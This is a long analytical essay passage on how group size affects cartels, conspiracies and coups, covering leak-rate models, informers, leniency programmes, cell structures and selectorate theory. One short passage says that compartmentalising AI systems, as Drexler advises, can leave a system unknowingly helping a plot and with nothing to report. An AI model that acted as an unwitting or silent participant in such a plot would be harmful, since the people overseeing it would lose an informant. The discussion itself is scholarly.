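A price war is a clumsy punishment because it costs the loyal members as much as the cheat. They may hesitate to start one, and a firm that expects this has less to fear from cheating. If they can hurt the cheat alone, for instance by undercutting it only in the region where it makes most of its sales, they can leave the rest of the agreement in place.

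In *Collusion among many firms*, Roux and Thöni (2015) ran experimental markets in which two, four, six or eight firms set quantities, with and without a way to punish a particular firm. Targeted punishment increased collusion in markets of every size. Among markets with more than two firms, the increase was greater in larger markets. They suggest that when firms can target punishment, collusion may be easier with more firms, contrary to the usual view.

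The quantity market described earlier shows how this could happen. A firm that cheats for one period gains extra profit equal to about 6% of the cartel's total profit if there are two firms, 14% if there are four and 19% if there are eight. The gain stays below 25% however many firms there are. Meanwhile, the number of firms that could punish the cheat rises from one to three to seven. If each can impose the same penalty, the total penalty grows faster than the gain from cheating.

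Targeted punishment depends on enough members being willing to punish. If punishing costs something, each would rather leave it to the others, and that temptation grows with the group. The members also have to know who cheated, which Stigler thought especially hard in a large market. Targeted punishment can make a large cartel easier to hold together than a small one only where monitoring is good enough.

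### Central monitors

Large cartels have often solved the monitoring problem through a trade association. If every member reports its sales to one office, members don't have to guess from their own losses whether someone is cheating. In the example of the sixty stolen customers, each of the twenty rivals saw only three leave, but the association would see that one firm had gained sixty. It could then name the cheat to the other members, who could punish only that firm.

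The economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from meetings of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners in the 1920s and 1930s. They found that it standardised the terms on which refiners sold, which made secret discounts easier to notice, but did not fix prices directly. Members also used the meetings to decide whether somebody had cheated and to explain moves that others might have mistaken for cheating. Some refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated only mildly and the cartel survived, so it evidently wasn't held together by the threat of a permanent price war, as in the textbook model.

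The meetings may have mattered more than the statistics. In a laboratory market, Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020, *Communication and Market Sharing*) found that letting firms discuss their plans raised prices substantially, even though the plans were non-binding, while letting them share verifiable records of their past conduct raised prices only slightly. Records may matter more in an industry where secret discounts are common, but the result still suggests that a central office helps a cartel at least as much by coordinating its members as by monitoring them.

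A central monitor also creates a new weakness, because the association's files can hold enough evidence to convict every member. In a cartel without a monitor, each member may know about only a few of the others.

### Partial cartels

Some firms in a large industry can also collude without the rest, but how many must join depends on how the outsiders respond. Suppose ten equal firms choose quantities, some of them act as a single firm, and each of the others produces whatever earns it the most. If nine collude, each of the nine earns about 50% more than under full competition. If only eight collude, each of them earns about 5% less, because the two outsiders increase their output when the cartel cuts its own. The cartel therefore needs at least nine of the ten firms. By the same calculation, it would need 17 out of 20 or 92 out of 100.

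Firms in this market also have a strong incentive to refuse to join. When nine firms collude, the tenth earns nine times as much as each of them, so every firm would like the cartel to exist but would prefer to stay outside it.

Partial cartels work better if the firms outside them cannot expand. A few large producers that own most of an industry's mines can cut output without worrying much about dozens of small ones already working at full capacity. Adding small firms to such an industry barely changes how many firms must cooperate for the cartel to work. The distribution of capacity is therefore a better guide to how hard it is to collude there than the number of firms.

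### Enforcement among strangers

The punishments described so far require the victims to find the cheat again. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a group may be able to deter cheating even when victims cannot do this. In his model, people meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. They do not recognise one another, and each remembers only what happened in their own meetings.

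Suppose people cooperate until someone cheats them, and then cheat everyone they meet. A single act of cheating spreads through the group. The victim cheats someone else in the next round, both of them cheat their next partners, and eventually the original cheat meets nobody who still cooperates. A patient person may therefore decide not to cheat first. Kandori proved that this can sustain cooperation in a group of any given size, if people are patient enough and being cheated is bad enough that a victim would rather cheat than risk being cheated again.

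Punishment takes longer to arrive in a larger group, but not by much, because the number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first. If one member starts cheating, the cheating takes about 5 rounds to reach nearly everyone in a group of 10, about 9 rounds in a group of 100 and about 13 rounds in a group of 1,000.

Mistakes are a bigger problem for large groups. If each person cheats by accident once in a thousand rounds, the chance that somebody does so in any round is 1% in a group of 10 and 63% in a group of 1,000. Under this rule, a single accident eventually destroys all cooperation. A large community of strangers would need a way to forgive, but forgiveness also reduces the penalty for deliberate cheating.

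In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky derive a more general limit for groups in which each member's conduct is subject to some random error. If monitoring yields too little information per member in each period, relative to the members' impatience (1 − δ), almost everyone does what benefits them most at the moment, whatever scheme of rewards and punishments the group adopts. A larger group can cooperate as well as a small one only if its monitoring improves along with its size, or if its members are more patient.

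Suppose a cartel has one inspector, who checks one randomly chosen member each period, and nobody else can detect cheating. A member that cheats gains a fixed amount each period until the inspector catches it, then loses the same amount each period forever. Cheating does not pay as long as the cartel has no more than δ/(1 − δ) members, where δ is the discount factor. The limit is 9 members if δ is 0.9 and 99 if it is 0.99. A second check each period would double the limit.

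### Do large groups fail to act together?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued more broadly that large groups tend to fail to serve their common interest unless they can coerce their members or offer rewards that only contributors receive. When a group works for something that all its members will share, each member bears the full burden of their own contribution but receives only part of the benefit. That part is often smaller in a larger group, so members do less and hope that others will do more. Political scientists call the idea that small groups can therefore defeat large ones the group-size paradox.

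Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) that this does not follow in general. In their model, groups compete for a prize, members choose how much effort to put in, and a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The result depends on how quickly effort gets harder as a person does more of it.

In one example, a group of 80 and a group of 10 compete for a sum of money that the winners will split equally. If each additional hour of work is as burdensome to a member as the last, Olson is right, and the large group wins one time in nine. If the burden rises with the square of the hours worked, the two groups are equally likely to win. If it rises with the cube, the large group wins two times in three, because each of the 80 works a quarter as much as each of the 10, but together they do twice as much work. A large group can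 divide the work among so many members that nobody has to work the last, most burdensome hours.

Large groups do better still if the winners do not have to divide the prize, as when a change in the law benefits every member in full. The large group then wins about 74% of the time, even if the cost of effort rises only with the square of the effort.

Esteban and Ray's result applies to plots in which everyone's efforts add up and no one is indispensable. If one of the 80 does nothing, the group loses little more than 1% of its effort, whereas a single firm that undercuts an 80-firm price cartel takes the whole market.

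## Informers, leaks and the reluctance to report

One member can also end a plot by revealing it, on purpose or by accident. If each of n members independently gives the secret away with probability q, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each member independently has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for ten members and 63% for a hundred. This is the usual reason for thinking that large conspiracies fail. But people may be less likely to report a plot when others also know about it, and a leak doesn't harm the plot if everyone ignores it.

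### Estimating the leak rate

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to measure how often people leak, using three scandals that came to light. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a mass surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI.

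| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes calculated each leak rate by assuming that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He meant the rates as minimums, so he used high estimates of how many people were involved, such as the entire NSA staff of 30,000. At the lowest of the three rates, a conspiracy can have at most 1,257 members if its risk of exposure is to stay below 5% over ten years, or 125 over a century. At the FBI rate, the ten-year limit would be 21.

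In the original paper, Grimes mistakenly applied a formula for a constant number of conspirators to groups that shrink as their members die. As a result, the calculated chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time. Readers criticized the equations in the *Reader Comments* (2016) on the website of PLOS ONE, which published the paper, and Grimes fixed them in a *Correction* (2016). His figures for groups of constant size did not change.

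*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* restates his model but keeps another flaw. It uses the chance of at least one leak in a year where it should use the average number of leaks, so the model never allows for more than one leak a year. The error hardly matters for a conspiracy of a thousand people. But for a faked moon landing, which he assumes 411,000 people would have known about, he calculates that the chance of exposure would reach 95% in 3.7 years, when his own leak rate implies about 1.8.

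Grimes's data are a bigger problem than his mathematics. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at exposed conspiracies. Nobody can count the ones that stayed secret, so the true leak rate could be much lower. Grimes concedes that this may bias his estimate, but thinks his high estimates of how many people were involved more than offset the bias.

Hagen also objects to the head counts, because the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many people in it know a secret. He suggests that a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal a fake moon landing. With 300 people and Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance of exposure would take about 2,400 years to reach 95%. But perhaps only 300 people at the NSA knew about PRISM. If so, the leak rate was a hundred times higher, and the chance of exposure with 300 people at NASA would reach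 95% in 26 years. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on head counts that nobody knows.

The study also cannot show that larger groups leak more, because Grimes assumed that each extra person adds the same risk. His cases barely support this assumption. PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years, although by his count PRISM involved sixty times as many people.

In any case, these rates are of little use for coups. At the lowest one, the chance of a leak among a thousand plotters would be about 1 in 3,000 in a month, which is far too low. An official who learns of a coup may be promoted for reporting it and executed for keeping quiet, whereas an NSA employee who revealed PRISM could expect only trouble.

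### Recruiting people who might report

The most dangerous moment for a plotter may be the invitation itself. Suppose a plotter approaches people one at a time. Each joins with probability p, reports the plot with probability r, or declines and keeps quiet. In a large pool, a quiet refusal costs the plotter nothing. Of the responses that matter, a share p/(p + r) are acceptances, and the plotter needs k of them before the first report. The chance of that is

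(p/(p + r))ᵏ.

If p is 0.2 and r is 0.05, four out of five of these responses are acceptances. The plotter then has a 33% chance of recruiting five people before anyone reports, and an 11% chance of recruiting ten.

The table shows how the chance of recruiting five people depends on the size of the pool. The second column repeats the earlier case in which nobody reports. In the third, the plotter approaches people one at a time and stops after recruiting five. In the last, the plotter invites everyone at once, so a single informer anywhere in the pool stops the plot.

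| Pool | Nobody ever reports | One at a time | Everyone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.006 |

If the plotter approaches people one at a time, a larger inner circle helps the plotter only up to a limit that depends on the quorum. A ruler with fifty officials can add fifty more without making this plot more likely to succeed. If the plotter has to invite everyone at once, a larger pool starts to protect the ruler when it exceeds about 25 people.

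The ceiling assumes that the plotter can't tell who is likely to report. Real plotters start with relatives, old classmates and people with a grudge against the ruler. If the people they approach report with probability 0.01 instead of 0.05, the chance of recruiting five rises from 0.33 to 0.78. A larger pool probably contains more people who are unlikely to report, so it can still help a plotter who can identify them.

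The model also leaves out leaks after recruitment. To find five recruits in a large pool, the plotter must approach twenty people on average, and the fifteen who decline without reporting the plot still know about it. If each of the twenty has a 1% chance of letting something slip before the coup, there is an 18% chance that at least one will.

### Why each witness may leave it to the others

So far, the chance that a person reports has not depended on how many others could report. But if ten officials know about a plot, each may hope that one of the other nine will go to the ruler. Diekmann (1985) modelled this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n people gains b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person would rather act than have nobody act, but would prefer that somebody else did it.

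Suppose each official stays silent with the same probability, x. Reporting gives an official b − c for certain. Staying silent gives b unless all the others stay silent too, so it is worth b(1 − xⁿ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise every official would choose whichever was better. This gives xⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and the chance that nobody reports is

xⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

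If the loss from reporting is a quarter of the benefit a report brings each official (c/b = 0.25), the chance that nobody reports is 6% with two officials, 18% with five and 21% with ten, and it approaches 25% as the group grows. The chance that any particular official reports falls from 75% with two officials to 29% with five and 14% with ten.

Adding potential informers makes a report less likely. In equilibrium, each official must be indifferent between reporting and staying silent, which happens only when there is a 75% chance that at least one of the others will report, however large the group is. The official's own chance of reporting raises the overall chance above 75%, but it shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The harm to the ruler is therefore limited, because even a very large group fails to report only a quarter of the time. If the danger of reporting offsets 80% of the benefit,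 however, a large group stays silent 80% of the time.

Psychologists call the underlying tendency diffusion of responsibility. It became famous after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which almost forty neighbours supposedly watched without calling the police. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it* that later research found no evidence of so many passive witnesses. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané did find that people were less likely to report an emergency when they thought more bystanders were present. But each group contained only one real subject, so the experiment couldn't show whether a larger group was less likely to get help for the victim.

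*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of 2 to 12 people over 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

Goeree and colleagues explain this by supposing that people do not always choose the better option, especially when the options are almost equally good. In a large group, a few such choices are enough to produce a volunteer. If each of a hundred people volunteered only 5% of the time, at least one would volunteer 99% of the time.

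Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups, with 648 participants each making one decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% of people volunteered in groups of three, 20% in groups of fifteen and 21% in a group of 103. The equilibrium prediction for the largest group was below 1%. At least one person volunteered in 67% of the groups of three at the lower cost, in 41% at the higher cost, and in all sixteen of the larger groups.

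In these experiments, larger groups did better even though their members were tempted to leave the task to others. Reporting a plot is harder than giving up a few euros, because the informer may have to betray a friend or face revenge. If fear keeps nearly everyone silent, a larger group may still lack the occasional volunteer who helped larger groups succeed in the laboratory.

People's motives also matter. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) had one person divide a sum of money among several others. Some of them, the insiders, knew how large the sum was and could tell the outsiders, who might otherwise reject a small offer as unfair. Insiders gained by revealing a small sum, while revealing a large one could help only the outsiders. An earlier version of the paper reports that insiders who expected to profit from speaking did not leave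 it to others, even if they could have gained more by doing so. When they had only altruistic reasons, they left it to others much more often. A ruler who wants informers would therefore do well to make sure that each of them gains personally.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities use leniency programmes to encourage cartel members to report. The first member to confess and supply enough evidence usually pays no fine, and many authorities also reduce the fines of members who confess later. This can weaken the temptation, described by the volunteer's dilemma, to wait for someone else to report, because a firm that waits may have to pay the full fine.

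*An Experimental Study of Leniency Programs* (Hamaguchi and Kawagoe, 2005) reports that firms cooperated under the European Union's leniency programme in 17 of the 24 cases in which the EU imposed fines between 1996 and 2002. It then tests whether cartel size affects how well leniency works. Students in Kyoto played as members of fourteen two-firm cartels and twelve seven-firm cartels. The rules forced them to collude, and in each round they chose whether to report the cartel. A single report dissolved it.

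A member could expect about 157 points for staying silent if the others did too, and 115 for reporting. On these figures, no member of a cartel of either size had a reason to report first. Even so, cartels of seven dissolved more often than pairs. Limiting the reduced fine to the first firm to report, rather than giving it to every firm that reported, made no significant difference.

This could happen even if members of the larger cartels were just as loyal. If each member reports in 5% of rounds, a pair has a 90% chance of surviving a round and a cartel of seven has a 70% chance. Fear may add to the effect, because a member who expects someone else to report does better to report too, and each member of a cartel of seven has six others to worry about.

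*Group size effects on cartel formation* (Hamaguchi, Kawagoe and Shibata, 2009) included a version of the experiment in which firms that reported received a reward as well as escaping the fine. Rewards were very effective at breaking up cartels. In an earlier experiment, however, Jose Apesteguia and colleagues let subjects decide whether to form a cartel at all, and found that the most cartels formed when the authority offered rewards. Some firms may have joined a cartel in order to report it and collect the reward. A ruler who pays informers has a similar problem, because courtiers may invent or encourage plots.

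Leniency can even strengthen a cartel. Hamaguchi points out, in a later review in Japanese, that members can threaten to confess if anyone breaks the agreement. A firm considering undercutting the others then has to fear a fine as well as a price war, so the evidence each member could give to the authorities also helps deter cheating.

The risk of detection can also affect how many firms a cartel admits. *Competition Policy and Cartel Size* (Bos and Harrington, 2014) showed in a theoretical model that the largest stable cartels are smaller when there is a competition authority, with small firms that would otherwise have joined left outside. This makes sense if a small firm can reveal as much as a large one but contributes less to keeping prices high. Plotters may therefore limit their numbers even when more people are willing to join.

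### Limiting what each member can reveal

Plotters who need many people can limit what each person knows. The classic method is to divide an organisation into cells, small groups whose members know each other but almost nobody else in the organisation. Louis Auguste Blanqui organised French revolutionaries this way in the nineteenth century, and European partisans did the same in the Second World War, often with only two or three people in a cell.

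Secrecy between cells helps most when a plot can do without some of its members. Suppose an organisation has a hundred members, and each has a 1% chance of confessing to the police. If everyone knows everyone else, there is a 63% chance that the police learn all hundred names. If the members work in pairs and each knows only their partner, there is still a 63% chance that somebody confesses, but the police find only about two people on average. A plot that needs only ninety members will then almost certainly survive, while one that needs all hundred still has a 63% chance of failing.

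Cells make it harder for members to build trust or punish a cheat, because they know little about each other. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008) models this trade-off by letting members of a criminal organisation give each other incriminating information about themselves. If Ann gives hers to Bob, he can punish her for failing to cooperate, so the others can rely on her more. But if the police catch Bob, they catch Ann too.

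The best structure depends on how likely the police are to catch each member. When everyone runs a similar risk, members should either share nothing or form pairs. When the risks differ enough, they should give their information to one or two people whom the police are unlikely to catch. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's 2006 working paper gives an example with four members. The police catch A and B with probability ¼ each, and C and D with a higher probability. A and B always exchange information with each other. If C confides in either of them, the police can reach C by catching A or B, which has a probability of 7/16. C should therefore confide in D if D's risk is below 7/16, and otherwise in A or B.

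If the police watch every member of an organisation equally, they may push the members into pairs, which are efficient and hard to uncover. Baccara and Bar-Isaac show that in such cases the police do better to leave one member alone and watch the others equally. The members then confide in the unwatched member, and the resulting hierarchy sustains less cooperation than the pairs would have.

Some organisations go further and hide the plot's existence from members. Hagen quotes the philosopher M. R. X. Dentith, who argues that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. An NSA analyst, for instance, may not know that the data they work with was collected illegally. Such people add to the number the plot needs but can't inform on it.

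Giving each AI system only the information its task requires, as Drexler advises, can make it less likely to report a plot. A system that sees only one step of a plan may help the plot without recognising it, and will then have nothing to report.

### Reports that nobody acts on

Grimes assumed that any leak from a conspirator is enough to end a conspiracy, and Hagen uses Grimes's own cases to show that this is wrong. In 2006, seven years before Snowden's leaks, the technician Mark Klein alleged that the telephone company AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but little changed. Two NSA employees, William Binney and Thomas Drake, also revealed relevant information to little effect, but Snowden had the advantage of bringing proof.

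The Tuskegee experiment was hardly a secret, since doctors had published its results in medical journals. Buxtun tried repeatedly to draw attention to it before he succeeded. A group that included Bill Jenkins of the Public Health Service sent an editorial condemning the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened.

Scepticism of this kind helps plotters. In the recruitment model, a plotter who needed five recruits had a 0.33 chance of finding them before the first report. The chance rises to 0.55 if the ruler believes only half of all reports and the plotter can carry on after the others, and to 0.88 if the ruler believes one in ten. But rulers have reason to be sceptical, because officials also falsely accuse their rivals. An AI critic that points out a flaw in a plan may be easier to believe than a courtier, because people who understand the plan well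 enough can check the flaw themselves.

Several witnesses can also make a report more credible. Suppose a ruler ignores a single accusation but acts when two people make the same one, and each witness reports independently with probability 0.2. The chance of at least two reports is 0.26 if five people know about the plot and 0.93 if twenty do. The reports have to be independent, however, because two officials who repeat the same rumour give the ruler no more evidence than one.

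## Why selectorate theory expects rulers to keep coalitions small

Instead of relying on informers, a ruler can try to leave supporters with nothing to gain from a plot. Selectorate theory addresses how much this costs and why it costs less when the ruler depends on few people. The theory comes from *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues. *The Dictator's Handbook*, which the reader cited against Drexler, is a popular version of it. Under the theory, rulers want a small circle of supporters, as the reader claims, but for different reasons than the reader gives.

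### Supporters and their rewards

The theory sorts the people of a country into nested groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and could become one of the leader's supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the supporters whose backing the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the voters and the coalition is roughly half of them. In a monarchy, the selectorate may be the royal family and the coalition a few senior princes. Anyone who wants to rule, including the current leader, needs enough supporters from the selectorate to form a winning coalition.

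Leaders reward their supporters with private goods and public goods. Private goods, such as cash, land or a licence to take bribes, go only to members of the coalition. Public goods, such as clean water or a free press, benefit everyone. A leader with £1 million can give ten supporters £100,000 each, which will probably please them more than a new road would. If the leader has a million supporters, the same money comes to £1 each, and the road is the better buy. Leaders therefore reward small coalitions mainly with private goods and large ones mainly with public goods.

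In the theory, leaders want above all to stay in power. After that, they want to keep as much of the government's revenue as possible for their own purposes.

### What a challenger can offer

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model the contest between a ruler and a challenger as a game that repeats every period. The ruler names a coalition of W people and says what each will get. A challenger then does the same, and must include at least one of the ruler's supporters. If any of the ruler's supporters sides with the challenger, the ruler loses power.

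The challenger can promise to hand out the whole treasury on the first day, but cannot make a believable promise about later years. Leaders like and trust some people more than others, which the theory calls affinity, and nobody knows a challenger's affinities in advance. Once in office, the new leader learns them, keeps the W most congenial members of the selectorate and drops the rest, including some who helped in the takeover. If every ranking is equally likely, each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of a lasting place. The current ruler has already done this sorting, so current supporters can expect to keep their places for as long as the ruler survives.

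In a Harvard talk recorded in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita described the supporter as choosing between a lump sum and a flow of income. The challenger offers a larger lump sum, but the income that follows it is much less certain.

A simplified case shows how much the ruler has to pay. Suppose there are only private goods and supporters value every pound equally. The government collects R each period, the ruler pays each supporter z, and δ is the discount factor. A supporter who stays gets z in every period, which is worth z/(1 − δ). A supporter who defects gets R/W at once, then a W/S chance of receiving z in every later period. The ruler survives if

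z/(1 − δ) ≥ R/W + (δ/(1 − δ)) × (W/S) × z.

Multiplying z by the number of supporters gives the smallest share of revenue that the ruler can safely spend on them:

(1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S).

With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, the ruler has to spend about 10% of revenue and can keep the rest. If the selectorate has only 20 members, a defector's chance of a lasting place under the new ruler rises from 1% to 50%. Defecting is then less risky, so the ruler has to spend 18% to keep the ten supporters loyal. If the coalition includes the whole selectorate, defecting carries no risk, and the ruler has to spend everything.

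Patience matters here, as it does in cartels. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the ruler must spend half of all revenue to keep ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, because they care much less about the future income they would lose by defecting.

Leaders can also spend less on each supporter over time, because those who have survived several rounds of sorting have good reason to think they will survive the next one. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, build this into the theory and predict that a leader's total spending on rewards falls with time in office.

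### Why public goods matter

In the simplified case, a ruler has little reason to shrink a coalition that is already small. In a selectorate of 1,000, cutting the coalition from twenty people to ten reduces the ruler's spending only from 10.2% of revenue to 10.1%. The challenger can give away the same treasury however many people share it, so the ruler has to match nearly the same total.

Public goods make a larger coalition more expensive. A supporter who loses a place in the coalition loses the bribes but can still use public goods such as roads, so spending on them does little to deter betrayal. As the coalition grows, both the ruler and the challenger rely more on public goods, and the ruler's advantage shrinks.

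The 2008 model also assumes that the benefit of a reward rises with its square root, so four times the money is only twice as good. This helps the ruler because it makes a huge one-off payment less tempting. The table applies that assumption to a selectorate of 1,000 with a discount factor of 0.9. In the last column, a unit of public goods costs as much as a unit of private goods for ten people. For simplicity, revenue stays fixed, although in the full model public goods also make the economy more productive.

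| Supporters the ruler needs | Share of revenue spent, private goods only | Share of revenue spent, private and public goods |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 64% |

These are illustrations, not estimates of any government's spending, but they show that the saving from a small coalition depends heavily on public goods, which are unrelated to plots.

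### How this differs from the reader's reason

In the formal model, every coalition member is essential by definition, so a single supporter can bring down the ruler by defecting, whether the coalition has ten members or a hundred. A rebel inside the coalition therefore doesn't need to gather allies, and a larger coalition doesn't make rebellion easier in the way the reader thought.

The two accounts also differ in what the ruler changes. In the reader's account, the ruler shrinks the pool of possible plotters but doesn't change the number needed for a plot to succeed. In selectorate theory, a challenger needs a coalition of the same size as the ruler's, so a ruler who comes to need fewer supporters also lowers the number a challenger needs. The theory also implies that the ruler should want a large selectorate, which enlarges the pool. If each person's willingness to join stayed the same,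 the smaller coalition and the larger pool would both make a plot easier.

A large pool of potential replacements makes the ruler safer only because it makes people less willing to join a plot. In the earlier recruitment model, where each person joined with probability 0.2, a plotter who needed five people had a 0.37 chance of finding them in a pool of twenty and a higher chance in a pool of fifty. But if people in the larger pool are so easy to replace that each would join with probability 0.05, the chance falls to 0.10. Selectorate theory offers an explanation for people's willingness to join, which the recruitment model took as given.

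If supporters sometimes defect against their own interest, out of anger or because they have misjudged the challenger, the chance that at least one of them does so rises with the size of the coalition, as it does with leaks. This would be a sound reason to depend on few people if any one of them could end the ruler's career, but most rulers can survive the loss of one minister.

### The reasoning in The Dictator's Handbook

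The first rule for rulers in *The Dictator's Handbook* is to keep the winning coalition as small as possible, because a leader who relies on few people has more control and more freedom in spending money. The second rule is to keep the selectorate as large as possible, because a leader with many substitutes can easily replace a supporter who causes trouble. The theory's reasons for these rules are that supporters should be cheap and replaceable, and neither rule is about a rebel who needs a certain number of allies.

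The book's opening case is Bell, a poor town of about 36,600 people near Los Angeles. Its city manager, Robert Rizzo, earned $787,000 a year by 2010, up from $72,000 when the town hired him in 1993. Four of the five council members received almost $100,000 each, while councils in comparable towns paid about $4,800. The council could pay this much because a special election in 2005, in which fewer than 400 people voted, had freed the town from a state limit on council pay. Bell had about 9,400 registered voters, but 473 votes would have been enough to win a seat in the 2009 council election.

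Bell's small coalition let its leaders keep more money, and it may also have made their pay easier to hide. The council could dismiss Rizzo, and Rizzo could tell voters what the council was paying itself, so each depended on the other's silence. The fifth council member, Lorenzo Velez, received only about $8,000 a year, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that his colleagues would not have wanted him to find out about their pay. A larger group would have had to split the money among more people, any of whom might have talked.

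The reader may still be right about why dictators purge their inner circles, but the book's two rules are not evidence for that explanation, because a ruler who follows them would behave much the same even if no rebel ever needed more than one ally.

### Coups, revolts and purges

The original theory mainly covered rivals who compete for office under the existing rules. In *Political Succession*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2017) extended it to coups, revolutions and the illness of a leader. They describe how a ruler can respond to each danger, and argue that a greater risk of losing power in one way also raises the risk of losing it in the others.

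The extension depends on what the coalition's members want. A ruler always prefers a small coalition, and people outside it always prefer a large one, but members do worst when the coalition is of intermediate size. This is true even in the simplified case with only private goods. Suppose revenue is £1 million, the selectorate has 1,000 members and the discount factor is 0.9. Each supporter gets about £10,100 in a coalition of 10, £360 in a coalition of 556 and £1,000 if everyone belongs. Each new member at first reduces the others' shares, but eventually the ruler has to spend so much more to keep the coalition loyal that each share rises again. With public goods in the model, members of large coalitions do better still.

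A member who keeps their place in a mid-sized coalition can therefore gain whether it shrinks or grows. If the ruler in this example cuts the coalition from 100 people to 50, each remaining member's income rises from about £1,100 to £2,100, while the ruler's total spending falls by about £5,000. The ruler has to pay them more because a challenger who needs only 50 supporters can also offer each of them twice as much. Because they gain from the purge, members who are confident of staying in may help to carry it out.

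Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that a ruler who fears a coup will purge and shrink the coalition. A ruler who fears a popular revolt will widen the coalition and spend more on public goods to win back some of the people who might rebel. When both dangers are high, the ruler has to guess which is greater, so institutions may change sharply in either direction.

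The dangers are connected because supporters' loyalty depends on whether they expect the ruler to last. If a revolt seems likely to succeed, members of the coalition may stand by the ruler, join the rebels hoping to keep their privileges, or overthrow the ruler themselves before the crowd does. Similarly, a dying ruler cannot promise years of income, so supporters begin to look for a successor. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect such a ruler to widen the coalition, since the successor will bear most of the cost.

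A purge can also provoke the coup it is supposed to prevent. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita explained that supporters who are paid more than their loyalty requires have to wonder why. The ruler may be unsure how much is enough, but then the overpayment should decline as the ruler learns. If it continues, supporters may conclude that a purge is coming and plot to avoid it. The ruler therefore has an incentive to hide who will lose their place.

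In the 2022 account, the ruler purges members who seem disloyal, while in the reader's account the ruler purges to leave a rebel with fewer colleagues to recruit. A ruler worried about particular people could replace them with trusted ones and keep the circle the same size, but a ruler worried that a rebel could recruit enough colleagues to succeed would leave the posts empty.

### Are supporters selfish and replaceable?

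In *The New Machiavelli*, a hostile review of the Handbook, Turchin objects to its view of human nature. He estimates that 20–30% of people in most large societies are purely selfish, and says the rest also care about friendship, honour, the good of others and values they regard as sacred. In the second part of the review, he adds that the book gives only examples of corrupt leaders, and that Rizzo, the best-paid city manager in the United States, was hardly typical.

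A commenter on the review replied that the theory can work even if some leaders are unselfish. A ruler who neglects essential supporters for the sake of the public will tend to lose power to one who does not, so selfish conduct spreads even if many people enter politics with good intentions. This defends the theory's account of rulers well, but it is weaker for supporters because no similar pressure removes an officer who stays loyal out of friendship. That matters because the ruler's spending depends on what officers will accept.

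Turchin's estimate that a quarter of people are purely selfish weakens the formal model less than he suggests, because in that model one defector is enough to bring down the ruler. At that rate, a coalition of ten people chosen at random contains at least one purely selfish person 94% of the time. The ruler then has to pay that person enough to stay loyal, and has to pay everyone else the same amount unless it is obvious who is selfish. The objection is much stronger if a coup needs several insiders. If it needs five of the ten, for example, a challenger who can offer only money would find enough purely selfish members in only 8% of coalitions.

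The assumption that supporters are interchangeable is also doubtful. A ruler needs some people who can command an army or run a central bank, and Egorov and Sonin note that hiring competent subordinates increases the risk of betrayal. Shih and Liu, in *Threats and Political Instability*, model dictators who have to tolerate dangerous lieutenants because those lieutenants are good at handling threats to the regime. Meanwhile, the lieutenants build up their own power, which can later lead to purges, coups or civil war.

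A large selectorate protects a ruler only to the extent that its members can do one another's jobs. Suppose a ruler draws ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, but only fifteen people in the country can do the work. A successor will need ten of the same fifteen, so a defector's chance of keeping a place is two thirds. In the simplified case with private goods, this raises the ruler's spending from 10% of revenue to 25%.

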